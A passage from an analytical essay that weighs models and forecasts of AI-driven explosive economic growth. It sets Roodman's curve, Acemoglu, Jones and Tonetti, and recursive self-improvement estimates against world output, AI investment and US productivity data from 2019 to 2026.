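or about 0.07% a year. The effect on GDP is larger because firms also invest more, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. He suspected that even his TFP figure was too high, because the studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brought the figure in his first draft down from 0.71% to below 0.55%. The journal version, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), keeps the same method.

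Many readers mistook the ten-year total for an annual gain. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) corrects this, but adds that 0.71 percentage points a year would be a plausible estimate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got almost exactly that figure after questioning some of Acemoglu's inputs. The table puts several estimates on a common basis. Apart from the 0.7, the figures for the other studies come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). The ten-year totals assume that each annual gain lasts for a decade.

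| Estimate | Measure | Added to annual growth | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 points | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP and productivity | about 0.15 points | 1.5% |
| OECD economists, 2024 | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 points | 2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.7 points (range 0.5 to 1.3) | 7% (range 5% to 14%) |
| OECD economists, 2025 | Output per worker in the countries most exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 4% to 14% |

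The highest of these estimates is almost twenty times the lowest, but none is close to explosive growth, and changing the inputs would not raise them to that level. With Acemoglu's cost saving, AI would have to affect half of all tasks to produce a 7% gain. If it affected every task, the gain would be 14.4% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year. His formula suits small, one-off savings on a fixed set of tasks. It leaves out growth in the number of AI workers, automated research and any further automation after the decade's savings have been made. In the arithmetic behind GATE, by contrast, machines can do unlimited amounts of the work they take over.

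According to the forum post, Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but omits the most important ones. That is a fair criticism of how people use his number, often to answer Davidson. The calculation is a reasonable estimate of what the tools of 2023 would do by the early 2030s, but it becomes less informative as AI improves because both inputs describe those early tools.

### Automating production and automating research

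Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), starts from machines that can replace workers. It separates the case where machines make all the goods while people still do the research from the case where machines do the research while people still make the goods. Trammell and Korinek use history only to argue that growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution and so might speed up again.

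They find that automating production has the more reliable effect on growth. As in Davidson's report, this effect requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. Most studies find that it is no higher than 1 today, but if AI raised it above 1, growth would speed up under almost any standard assumptions.

The usual objection is that land and raw materials would run short. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not clearly rising. If the share stays constant, long-run growth is

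growth = rate of technical progress / resource share

When labour is also scarce, the share in the formula is about two thirds, so technical progress of 1.33% a year gives growth of 2%. Once resources are the only scarce input, the same technical progress gives growth of about 27% if their share is 5%, a little below Davidson's threshold, and 13% if their share is 10%.

But these are long-run rates, and an economy can take a long time to reach them. The fully automated economy above reinvests a quarter of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and starts with 0.3 units of output per unit of capital. With a 5% resource share and technology improving at its usual pace, its growth takes about 60 years to reach 10% and about 150 years to reach 20%. So the condition on production can hold without a growth explosion this century.

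Automated research might shorten the wait by speeding up technical progress. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the semi-endogenous growth model, technology *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*A*^(−*β*) × (research effort)^*λ*

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If machines do the research and people still make the goods, growth accelerates only when *λ*/*β* is above 1. Bloom's team estimates this ratio at about 1/3, so the condition fails, as it did in Davidson's report. Automating research would raise the long-run rate of technical progress only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

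If machines also make the goods, the condition is much easier to meet, because *λ*/*β* only has to exceed natural resources' share of income. Bloom's value for *λ*/*β*, 1/3, is far above the resource share of 5%. Natural resources would have to account for a third of all income to stop the acceleration.

Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why *λ*/*β* might be higher for AI researchers. As more people have gone into research, the average ability of researchers has probably fallen, whereas a company could run a million copies of its best AI system. Correcting for the fall in ability, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate a ratio of 3/5, which is still below 1. The ratio is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, but these industries may owe some of their progress to ideas from elsewhere. A temporary surge is also possible even if the condition fails. If AI software were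 as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The number of virtual researchers that Nvidia chips could run has been doubling about every ten months.

Other growth theories are less favourable. If experiments have to be done one after another, adding researchers soon stops helping. If each invention is profitable only until a better one replaces it, very fast progress would leave nobody with a reason to invest in the next one. Trammell and Korinek do not say how likely any of these cases is. One of the two has updated Nordhaus's tests with data to 2025 and still found no sign of an approaching growth explosion. The earlier results of those tests had made Davidson doubt an explosion before 2040.

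### Weak links

Charles Jones, who wrote the paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Benjamin Jones, has since studied with Christopher Tonetti how quickly a growth explosion might build up. Jones and Tonetti combine tasks much as GATE does, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so every task is essential. With two tasks of equal output and an elasticity of 1/2, making one unlimited only doubles total output, and any further rise requires more of the other. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

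In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch a task from people to machines when the costs are equal, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines then improve at the task faster than people would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the United States machines have improved faster by at least three percentage points a year. If American firms had kept the 1950 division of work between people and machines while machines improved just as fast, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

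These figures support Davidson's answer to people who say that a century of automation has left growth unchanged, because they imply that growth would have nearly stopped without new automation. But the precise percentage is less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti identified the tasks that firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic, and they warn that the numbers are preliminary.

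They then simulated two futures in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, income becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

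Jones and Tonetti describe even the second case as notably slow, but 2060 is only thirteen years after the date from Roodman's curve, and growth becomes very high well before then. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, gives growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. If growth then rose along a simple hyperbola to infinity in 2060, it would pass 30% in about 2051. Jones and Tonetti built their model to show how bottlenecks hold back an explosion, but it still allows one by mid-century if AI is as different from earlier technology as its developers expect.

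In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists take weak links seriously. But GATE also has tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, and it still produces explosive growth within years. The larger difference is the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimate from past decades and GATE derives from computing power and an enormous investment that nobody has made. The blog's author, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, likewise thinks Jones assumes automation will come later than it will.

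The historical pace of automation is a sensible starting point, but a general AI system might take over many tasks at once, as Besiroglu argued against Clancy. It might also do well on most tasks but fail on a few essential ones for decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. We can't use the model to predict how long that will take, because the last tasks are by definition the ones with no record of automation.

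### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The pace of automation could change quickly if AI accelerated research on AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether a self-sustaining acceleration has started, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Trammell is a co-author.

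The feedback loop they describe has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before it. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of capability to algorithms × response of research to capability > 1

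Cunningham and colleagues set the first term to 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They set the second to 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. At that value, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. The third term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

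Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped software engineers at all. By 2026 Anthropic's own staff thought it made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain may be smaller. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening, and they do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

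That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and if the entire fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the recent rate would already be at the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch, that efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below the 9% they observe. Estimates of slower progress raise the threshold, to 18% if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. Too little is known about spending inside AI companies for the calculation to establish whether the industry has reached the threshold.

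Meeting the condition would not guarantee an explosion in output. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, because a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, without becoming much better at most paid work. It might also improve only some of the algorithms. If two processes each use half the computing power needed to train an AI system, reducing one's use to zero would only double efficiency, and further gains would have to come from the other. Some algorithmic improvements may bring large gains only with more computing power, which the condition assumes is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one that raises economic growth.

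### What economists forecast

The most direct evidence on economists' expectations comes from a survey that Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), and about 400 members of the public. Participants forecast average annual US GDP growth over two five-year periods, first overall and then under each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

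In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, this includes AI that can act as a highly competent chief executive and robots that do every task in an autonomous factory. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents could assume that regulation or other obstacles would delay its use. On average, economists gave the scenario a 14% chance.

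| Median forecast of annual US growth | Overall, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' median for the late 2040s is far below explosive growth, although AI would by then have been able to do most work for at least fifteen years. The economists' forecasts are lower still. Growth of 3.4% for 25 years would leave the American economy 40% to 50% larger than it would be at the officially projected normal rate of about 1.7% to 2% a year. Benjamin Jones, assuming a very tight bottleneck, had calculated a 50% gain from AI that did only half of all tasks. The median economist must therefore expect severe bottlenecks, very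 slow adoption, or both.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed it, and only two of the economists came from their list of especially well-known ones. It also covers growth in only one country, and its rapid scenario doesn't include AI that can do every job, which the conditional argument assumes. So an economist could give these answers and still accept that growth would explode after full automation.

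Economists' central forecasts have hardly moved since Davidson's report. In the 2018 survey he used, no economist gave more than a 10% chance that growth in world income per person would average above 6% until 2100. In the new survey, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of that scenario gives little more than 1%. The two surveys covered different places and periods, so small differences between their results mean little.

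Economists' research has changed more than their forecasts. In the journal version of his essay, *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, and leading growth economists now publish models in which full automation leads to a growth explosion. They disagree with the takeoff modellers mostly about how long the explosion would take and which tasks would hold it back.

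When Karger and colleagues compared answers across the scenarios, they found that most of the disagreement about the long run was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Experts who came to agree about AI's abilities could therefore still make very different growth forecasts. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they expect different progress in AI.

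## World output from 2020 to 2026 against the projections

Six years of figures have come in since Roodman fitted his curve to data ending in 2019. The curve rises by 54% between 2019 and 2025, but world output rose by about 19%, almost exactly what steady growth of 3% a year would have produced. It is not obvious how much this should count against the growth-trend argument, because Roodman's model allows for large random shortfalls and growth was already well below the curve before 2020.

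### Growth since 2019

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank both publish world growth rates, but they weight countries differently. The IMF's headline rate values output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in local prices, such as a bus ride costing less in India than in Switzerland. This gives more weight to poorer countries, most of which have been growing faster. The World Bank's headline rate converts output at market exchange rates and is usually about half a percentage point lower. Roodman's GWP series uses purchasing power parity, so the IMF's rate is the fairer comparison for his curve.

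The IMF column comes from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, except for the last two rows, which use the October figures in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The rates at market exchange rates come from Statistics Times up to 2022 and from the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) after that. Growth on the curve follows from the formula given earlier, $30.7 quadrillion × (2047 − year)^(−1.79). For 2025, for example, it is (23/22)^1.79 − 1, or 8.3%.

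| Year | Growth, purchasing power (IMF) | Growth, market exchange rates | Growth on Roodman's curve | Actual GWP (2019 = 100) | Curve (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 | −2.7% | −2.9% | 6.7% | 97 | 107 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 104 | 114 |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 108 | 122 |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 7.6% | 111 | 132 |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 115 | 142 |
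| 2025 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 119 | 154 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 2.5% | 8.7% | 123 | 167 |

The pandemic caused the fall in world output in 2020 and the rebound in 2021. Growth averaged 1.9% a year over those two years, then settled between 3.3% and 3.8%. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, put the rate in recent years at around 3.3%, as quoted in the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026). That matches the average for 2008 to 2017 but is below the 3.7% average for 2000 to 2019 given in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026).

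If GWP had grown by 3.3% in both 2020 and 2021, it would have been about 22% above its 2019 level by 2025 instead of 19%. The pandemic therefore explains only about three points of the 35-point gap between the curve and the data.

In 2026 a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes oil will average $95.74 a barrel for the year. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, said growth would have dropped to 2.5% if countries had not drawn down reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand. Heavy investment in AI also offset part of the damage. But even before the war began, the IMF forecast growth of only 3.3% for 2026, which was already far below the curve.

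Potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain when it is neither overheating nor in recession, has been falling since the 2000s. The World Bank (2026) estimates that it was 3.6% a year for the world in the 2000s and 2.8% in the 2010s, and is about 2.2% this decade. It attributes the decline to weaker investment and slower growth in productivity and the labour force. The bank also expects the 2020s to be the worst decade for global growth since the 1960s (Fortune, 2026).

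### Growth per person and population

World output can keep growing at 3% while the richest countries slow down, because poorer ones are catching up. Davidson therefore looked separately at frontier growth, which has averaged about 2% per person since 1900. The closest IMF measure is output per person in the advanced economies, which include Japan and Italy as well as the United States. It fell by 4.4% in 2020, then rose by 6.0% in 2021, 2.5% in 2022, 0.9% in 2023, 1.2% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025.

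Over the six years this adds up to 7.8%, or about 1.3% a year. Growth of 2% a year would have given 12.6%. The pandemic does not explain the shortfall, because growth averaged only 1.2% in the last three years. The United States did better than the group, with total output up 15%, or 2.4% a year, though part of that came from population growth. The October figures are a little higher than the April ones. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives growth in the advanced economies' total output as 2.0% in 2025 and 2.1% in 2026.

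World GDP per person in 2025 was 10% above its level just before the pandemic, according to the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill (bbc.bm, 2026). That is growth of 1.6% a year at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, growth was closer to 2% a year, assuming that population grew by about 0.9% a year.

Population growth will contribute less to GWP growth from here on. The United Nations' 2024 projections imply that population will grow by an average of less than 0.4% a year until it peaks in the mid-2080s, compared with 0.83% now. If income per person kept growing by 2% a year, GWP growth would average about 2.4% until the peak and fall below 2% after it.

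Slower population growth could also slow technical progress, as Davidson expects. Based on the estimates by Bloom's team, population growth of 0.4% a year would sustain technical progress of little more than 0.1% a year in the long run. Progress has been much faster than that because a rising share of people have gone into research. That share can keep rising for a long time, especially in poorer countries, so the model predicts a slowdown but gives little indication of when it will happen.

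### How far the curve is off

Growth of 19.1% raises GWP in Roodman's series from $73.6 trillion in 2019 to $87.7 trillion in 2025. The curve passed that level in 2020 and reached $121 trillion by 2025. Some of that gap already existed in 2019, when the curve was at $79 trillion.

We can work out how much later the explosion would come if the curve had to pass through the 2025 figure. Keeping its shape and sliding it sideways, the time left in 2025 is

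(30,700 / 87.7)^(1/1.79) = 26.4 years

which gives 2051 instead of 2047. The same calculation with the 2019 figure leaves 29.1 years. In six years, then, the world covered a stretch that the curve covers in 2.7, and the date slipped by a little over three years. The remaining year or so of delay comes from the gap that already existed in 2019.

The delay is only four years because the formula does not take into account how fast the economy is actually growing. The shifted curve still requires growth of about 7% in 2026, more than double what the IMF expects. If we instead choose the explosion date to match actual growth, which averaged 3.4% from 2023 to 2025, it comes out at about 2079. The same calculation using growth in the 2010s gave around 2070. As long as growth does not accelerate, a date calculated this way gets a year later every year. To rejoin the original curve by 2030, GWP would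 have to grow by about 21% a year from 2026.

### How surprising the miss is

Roodman's published results are enough to estimate roughly where the actual figure falls in his model's range of outcomes.

We again follow *Y*^(−*B*), which on average falls by nearly the same amount each year, though the model's random shocks can speed up or slow down the fall. We can infer the size of those shocks from the chance that a simulated economy never explodes, which Roodman puts at 1 in 100 million for an economy starting in 10,000 BCE and 1 in 10^69 for one starting in 2019. Together with his value for *B* and his median date, these probabilities imply that growth in a single year, for an economy of today's size, has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

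Now set *Y*^(−*B*) to 1 in 2019. By 2025 the model expects it to have fallen to about 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Actual growth brings it down only to

1.191^(−0.55) = 0.91

That is about 0.9 standard deviations above the expected value, and puts output at roughly the 18th percentile. Nearly one in five simulated economies would have grown at least this slowly, so the six years do not refute the model by any usual statistical standard. If growth continues at 3%, output will be at about the 10th percentile in 2030 and the 5th in 2035.

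This result is much less favorable than the one in the abstract of Roodman's paper, where most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles. A forecast from 2019 is a harder test because the percentiles in the abstract come from simulations that begin in 10,000 BCE and have had thousands of years to spread out.

Even so, the 18th percentile may overstate how well the model has done. The model treats a 10-point swing in annual growth as normal, which makes it very hard to contradict. From 2022 to 2025, annual growth varied by no more than half a point, which would happen about once in 60,000 times if random swings were that large. Roodman preferred to use decade figures for recent times, so he was not trying to describe single years. But the size of the swings also affects the model's six-year range, and the modern world economy looks far less erratic than the model assumes.

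In Roodman's own test, the last four values up to 2019 were already below the model's medians. If the model were right, each value would have an even chance of being above or below its median, so the chance of four in a row below would be 1 in 16, and the chance of five in a row, counting the latest miss, would be 1 in 32. Most of this evidence was therefore available to anyone who read his post in 2020.

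We learn more by comparing Roodman's model with a rival forecast. A forecast of 3% growth a year, with a standard deviation of 5% on the six-year total, would have made the actual outcome about eight times as likely as Roodman's model did. Few people in this debate ever gave the two equal odds, but a reader who did so in 2019 should now give Roodman's model about one chance in nine.

Six years is also a short period on this scale, covering only a quarter of a doubling of GWP. Davidson's variant of the model, which has a median date of 2093, changes the growth rate only after GWP has risen by 60%, which takes 16 years at 3% growth. By 2025 the world was a little over a third of the way through one such step. Steady growth since 2019 is therefore almost no evidence against this variant, the more moderate way to extend the historical record.

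### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | What it implied for 2019 to 2025 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's curve, extended | GWP rises by 54% | It rose by 19% | Much too high, though within the model's own wide range |
| Steady growth of about 3% | GWP rises by 19.4% | It rose by 19.1% | Almost exactly right, with some luck |
| Davidson's slowdown without advanced AI | Slower growth per person over the century, with no figure for these years | About 1.3% a year in the advanced economies, below the 2% norm | Consistent, but barely tested |

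The forecast of 3% was right by luck. Growth outside the pandemic years was nearer 3.5%, and the losses of 2020, which nobody had predicted, brought the average down. The result also depends on the measure, since growth averaged only about 2.5% a year at market exchange rates. But no reasonable measure puts growth near the curve.

Davidson had expected growth to stay steady over a period like this. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, he wrote that, going by the historical data alone, he would trust the steady trend more for the near future because it rests on newer and better data. He would give the long acceleration more weight over longer periods. On that view, a good forecast for 2025 is weak evidence that 3% is also a good forecast for 2060.

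The slowdown he projected is harder to assess. The World Bank estimates that potential growth has fallen, but most of the fall came before he published his report, and the bank's explanation includes weak investment as well as a slower-growing workforce. Output per person in the advanced economies has grown by an average of 1.3% a year since 2019, which is slow by the standards of the past century but faster than the 0.8% a year between 2008 and 2017. There is no sign of a further slowdown since 2019, and the IMF projects growth of 1.3% again in 2031.

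Davidson's slow outcome was growth in income per person of less than 1.5% a year. The world figures of 1.6% and about 2% both exceed that, and the economists in the 2018 survey he used had forecast 2.1% on average. It is too early to tell from these figures whether growth is gradually slowing or was steady apart from the pandemic. Growing at 2% rather than 1.5% a year raises output by only about 3% after six years, but by about 16% after thirty.

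### Slow growth and the conditional argument

None of these scores applies to the conditional argument, because AI could not replace most labour in any of these years. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that even over time AI will affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, and The Korea Times reports that she includes jobs it will only change or improve.

Believers and sceptics expect much the same growth while people still do most of the work. Davidson's theory and Clancy's example both give steady growth at this stage, and growth in Jones and Tonetti's model speeds up only slowly if automation keeps to its past pattern. Both sides predicted ordinary growth for the early 2020s, so we cannot use ordinary growth in those years to judge which side is right about full automation.

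Faster growth would not necessarily have shown that AI workers can replace people and multiply as output grows. If building data centres raised world growth to 4% for a few years, that would show only that companies were spending heavily on AI.

Some models of the transition do include near-term predictions that can be tested against data. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% for 2027, while Epoch's GATE model, with its default settings, predicts 23%, a figure Epoch's own researchers did not believe. If the IMF is right, GATE's error will be evidence about how quickly automation gets under way, but it will leave open what happens once machines can do everything.

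The arithmetic behind that model also gives a rough limit on how much AI had automated by 2025. With GATE's default bottleneck, if AI automates 1% of all tasks in a year and does an unlimited amount of each, that year's growth rises by about 2.5 percentage points. Growth outside the pandemic years was about the same as before 2020, so AI cannot have been automating tasks anywhere near that fast, unless the arithmetic greatly overstates the gain.

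## The AI boom from 2022 to 2026 and its trace in the economy

World output grew at close to its usual pace between 2022 and 2026, while AI spending and AI companies' revenue grew far faster than 30% a year. Davidson expected explosive growth to appear in some part of the economy before it appeared in world output, so the boom could be the early sign he was looking for, or it could be another young industry growing quickly from a small base. The data so far look like an ordinary investment boom, but they would look much the same in the early years of explosive growth.

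### Spending and revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for most of the new data centres. The Financial Times put their capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion (reported in Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the 2026 plans rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October, when Microsoft cut its figure because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 the four firms spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. This was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a total of about $250 billion for that year.

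These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's on warehouses, and leave out other companies that build data centres. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* gives $380 billion for the five largest American technology firms in 2025, which is less than the other count gives for four. The level of spending is therefore uncertain, but it has clearly grown, since the same five firms spent only $155 billion in 2022.

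Profits no longer cover the firms' spending on AI. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative cash flow in the third quarter, and Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. The four firms lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their results.

Anthropic's accounts are the best source on an AI company's revenue, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Subtracting these from the nine-month total leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from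 the second to the third. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was running at nearly $70 billion a year, while a report in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. OpenAI has not published accounts that would show which figure is right. If the higher one is, the two companies together were taking in about $138 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of world output.

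### What the systems can do

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. By this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 3.5 minutes. At the same success rate, the task length was 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Task length therefore increased 200-fold in three years, while world output rose by about a tenth.

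METR puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warns that the test tasks are too short to give reliable figures above that, so the measure no longer works for the newest systems. The tasks also come mostly from software and related work, and METR can score them automatically. The measure requires only a 50% success rate, and a system that fails half the time would need close supervision in most jobs.

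On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which still gives readings, the best system scored 126 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that progress sped up in 2024, and since then the top score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year with no further acceleration. But the index has no natural unit, so a steady rise in points could accompany either steady or accelerating economic effects. Neither measure shows how much of the economy's work AI has taken over.

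### How the spending compares with world output

GATE's recommended sum for 2025, $25 trillion, was 24% of world output, which implies a world economy of about $104 trillion. The four firms' plans for 2026 come to about 0.7% of world output, or about 3% of the recommended sum. Judging by the model's figures, Potlogea and Ho saw no sign of a bubble, but in October 2026 shareholders worried that even the firms' much smaller planned spending might not pay off.

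Wachter and Wachter use the firms' spending to infer what they expect. They reason that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with investment. If the firms are investing sensibly, the spending projected through 2027 implies that they expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by a factor of about 2.7. That would be a remarkable gain for one industry, but the economy would become much larger only if other sectors made similar gains. The inference also assumes that the firms are right about their own interests, and each may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind the others.

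### How AI spending enters GDP

GDP adds up what people, companies and governments spend on final goods and services, adds exports and subtracts imports. Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $100 million and spends $60 million of that on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so American GDP rises by $40 million. The other $60 million counts towards Taiwan's GDP. In GWP, imports and exports cancel out, because one country's imports are another country's exports.

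Data-centre spending adds directly to a country's growth only if it rises from one year to the next. The four firms planned to spend about $320 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to about 1% of American GDP. If all of the increase went to data centres in the United States, with imports making up 60% of the cost, it would directly add about 0.4 percentage points to American growth and about 0.3 points to world growth.

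In the national accounts, a consumer's AI subscription counts as consumption, but a law firm's payment for an AI tool counts as a cost of producing legal services. The tool raises GDP only if the firm produces more or better services, or produces the same services with fewer resources and frees the rest for others to use. AI companies' revenue can therefore grow very fast without adding the same amount to GDP.

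Much of the disagreement over how much AI investment added to American growth in 2025 comes from different treatment of imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. That category also includes ordinary computers and software. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the whole year at close to zero, because much of the equipment came from abroad. Neither figure measures how fast the economy would have grown without the boom, since some of the money, electricity and construction workers would have gone to other projects.

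Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a consultancy, counted AI investment as a major support for American growth in 2025, and said that people whose technology shares had risen also added to growth by spending more. It found AI's effect on productivity less clear, with tentative signs of a small boost. The IMF's account of the war's effects implies that AI investment helped keep world growth near 3% in 2026. None of this is evidence that AI has begun to replace workers.

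### The dispute over US productivity

A better sign would be faster growth in output per hour worked. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw the start of an AI-driven acceleration in the figures for 2025. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% that year, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson has long argued that productivity follows a J-curve after a general-purpose technology arrives. Companies first spend years retraining staff and reorganising work, which shows up as a cost, and the gains come later.

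The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubts that AI caused the rise in productivity growth. Productivity growth is output growth minus growth in hours, so it can rise even if output grows no faster than before. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the years through 2025 with 2013 to 2019 and finds that annual growth in labour input fell by about 1.3 percentage points, while output growth hardly changed. That fall equals the whole rise in productivity growth that Brynjolfsson reports. Companies that had kept too many workers during a downturn would produce the same pattern by letting the extra workers go, without any new technology.

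Growth in capital input also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with a broad shift from workers to machines. The technology firms' record spending was evidently not enough to speed up investment across the economy.

A rough calculation suggests that AI could account for only about a third of the rise in productivity growth. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, workers used generative AI in 4.1% of their hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by the middle of 2025. If AI cut the time needed by 27%, the saving Acemoglu took from earlier experiments, the increase in use would have saved about 0.4% of all working time, a useful gain for less than a year. Use has probably grown since then, and AI agents can now do longer tasks, so the contribution in 2026 may have been larger.

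Some critics expect much less. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that AI tools will have a disappointing effect on total productivity and that the boom cannot last. A year or two of data can't settle this, because productivity growth often rises or falls by a percentage point for reasons unrelated to technology. But output growth has not risen, which matters more for the argument about explosive growth. Producing the usual amount with fewer hours is progress, but it starts a feedback loop only if the people and money it frees go into producing more.

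### From tasks to output

AI has changed programming more than any other work, so programming is a good place to see how much gains on individual tasks increase finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (summarised by MIT Sloan, September 2026).

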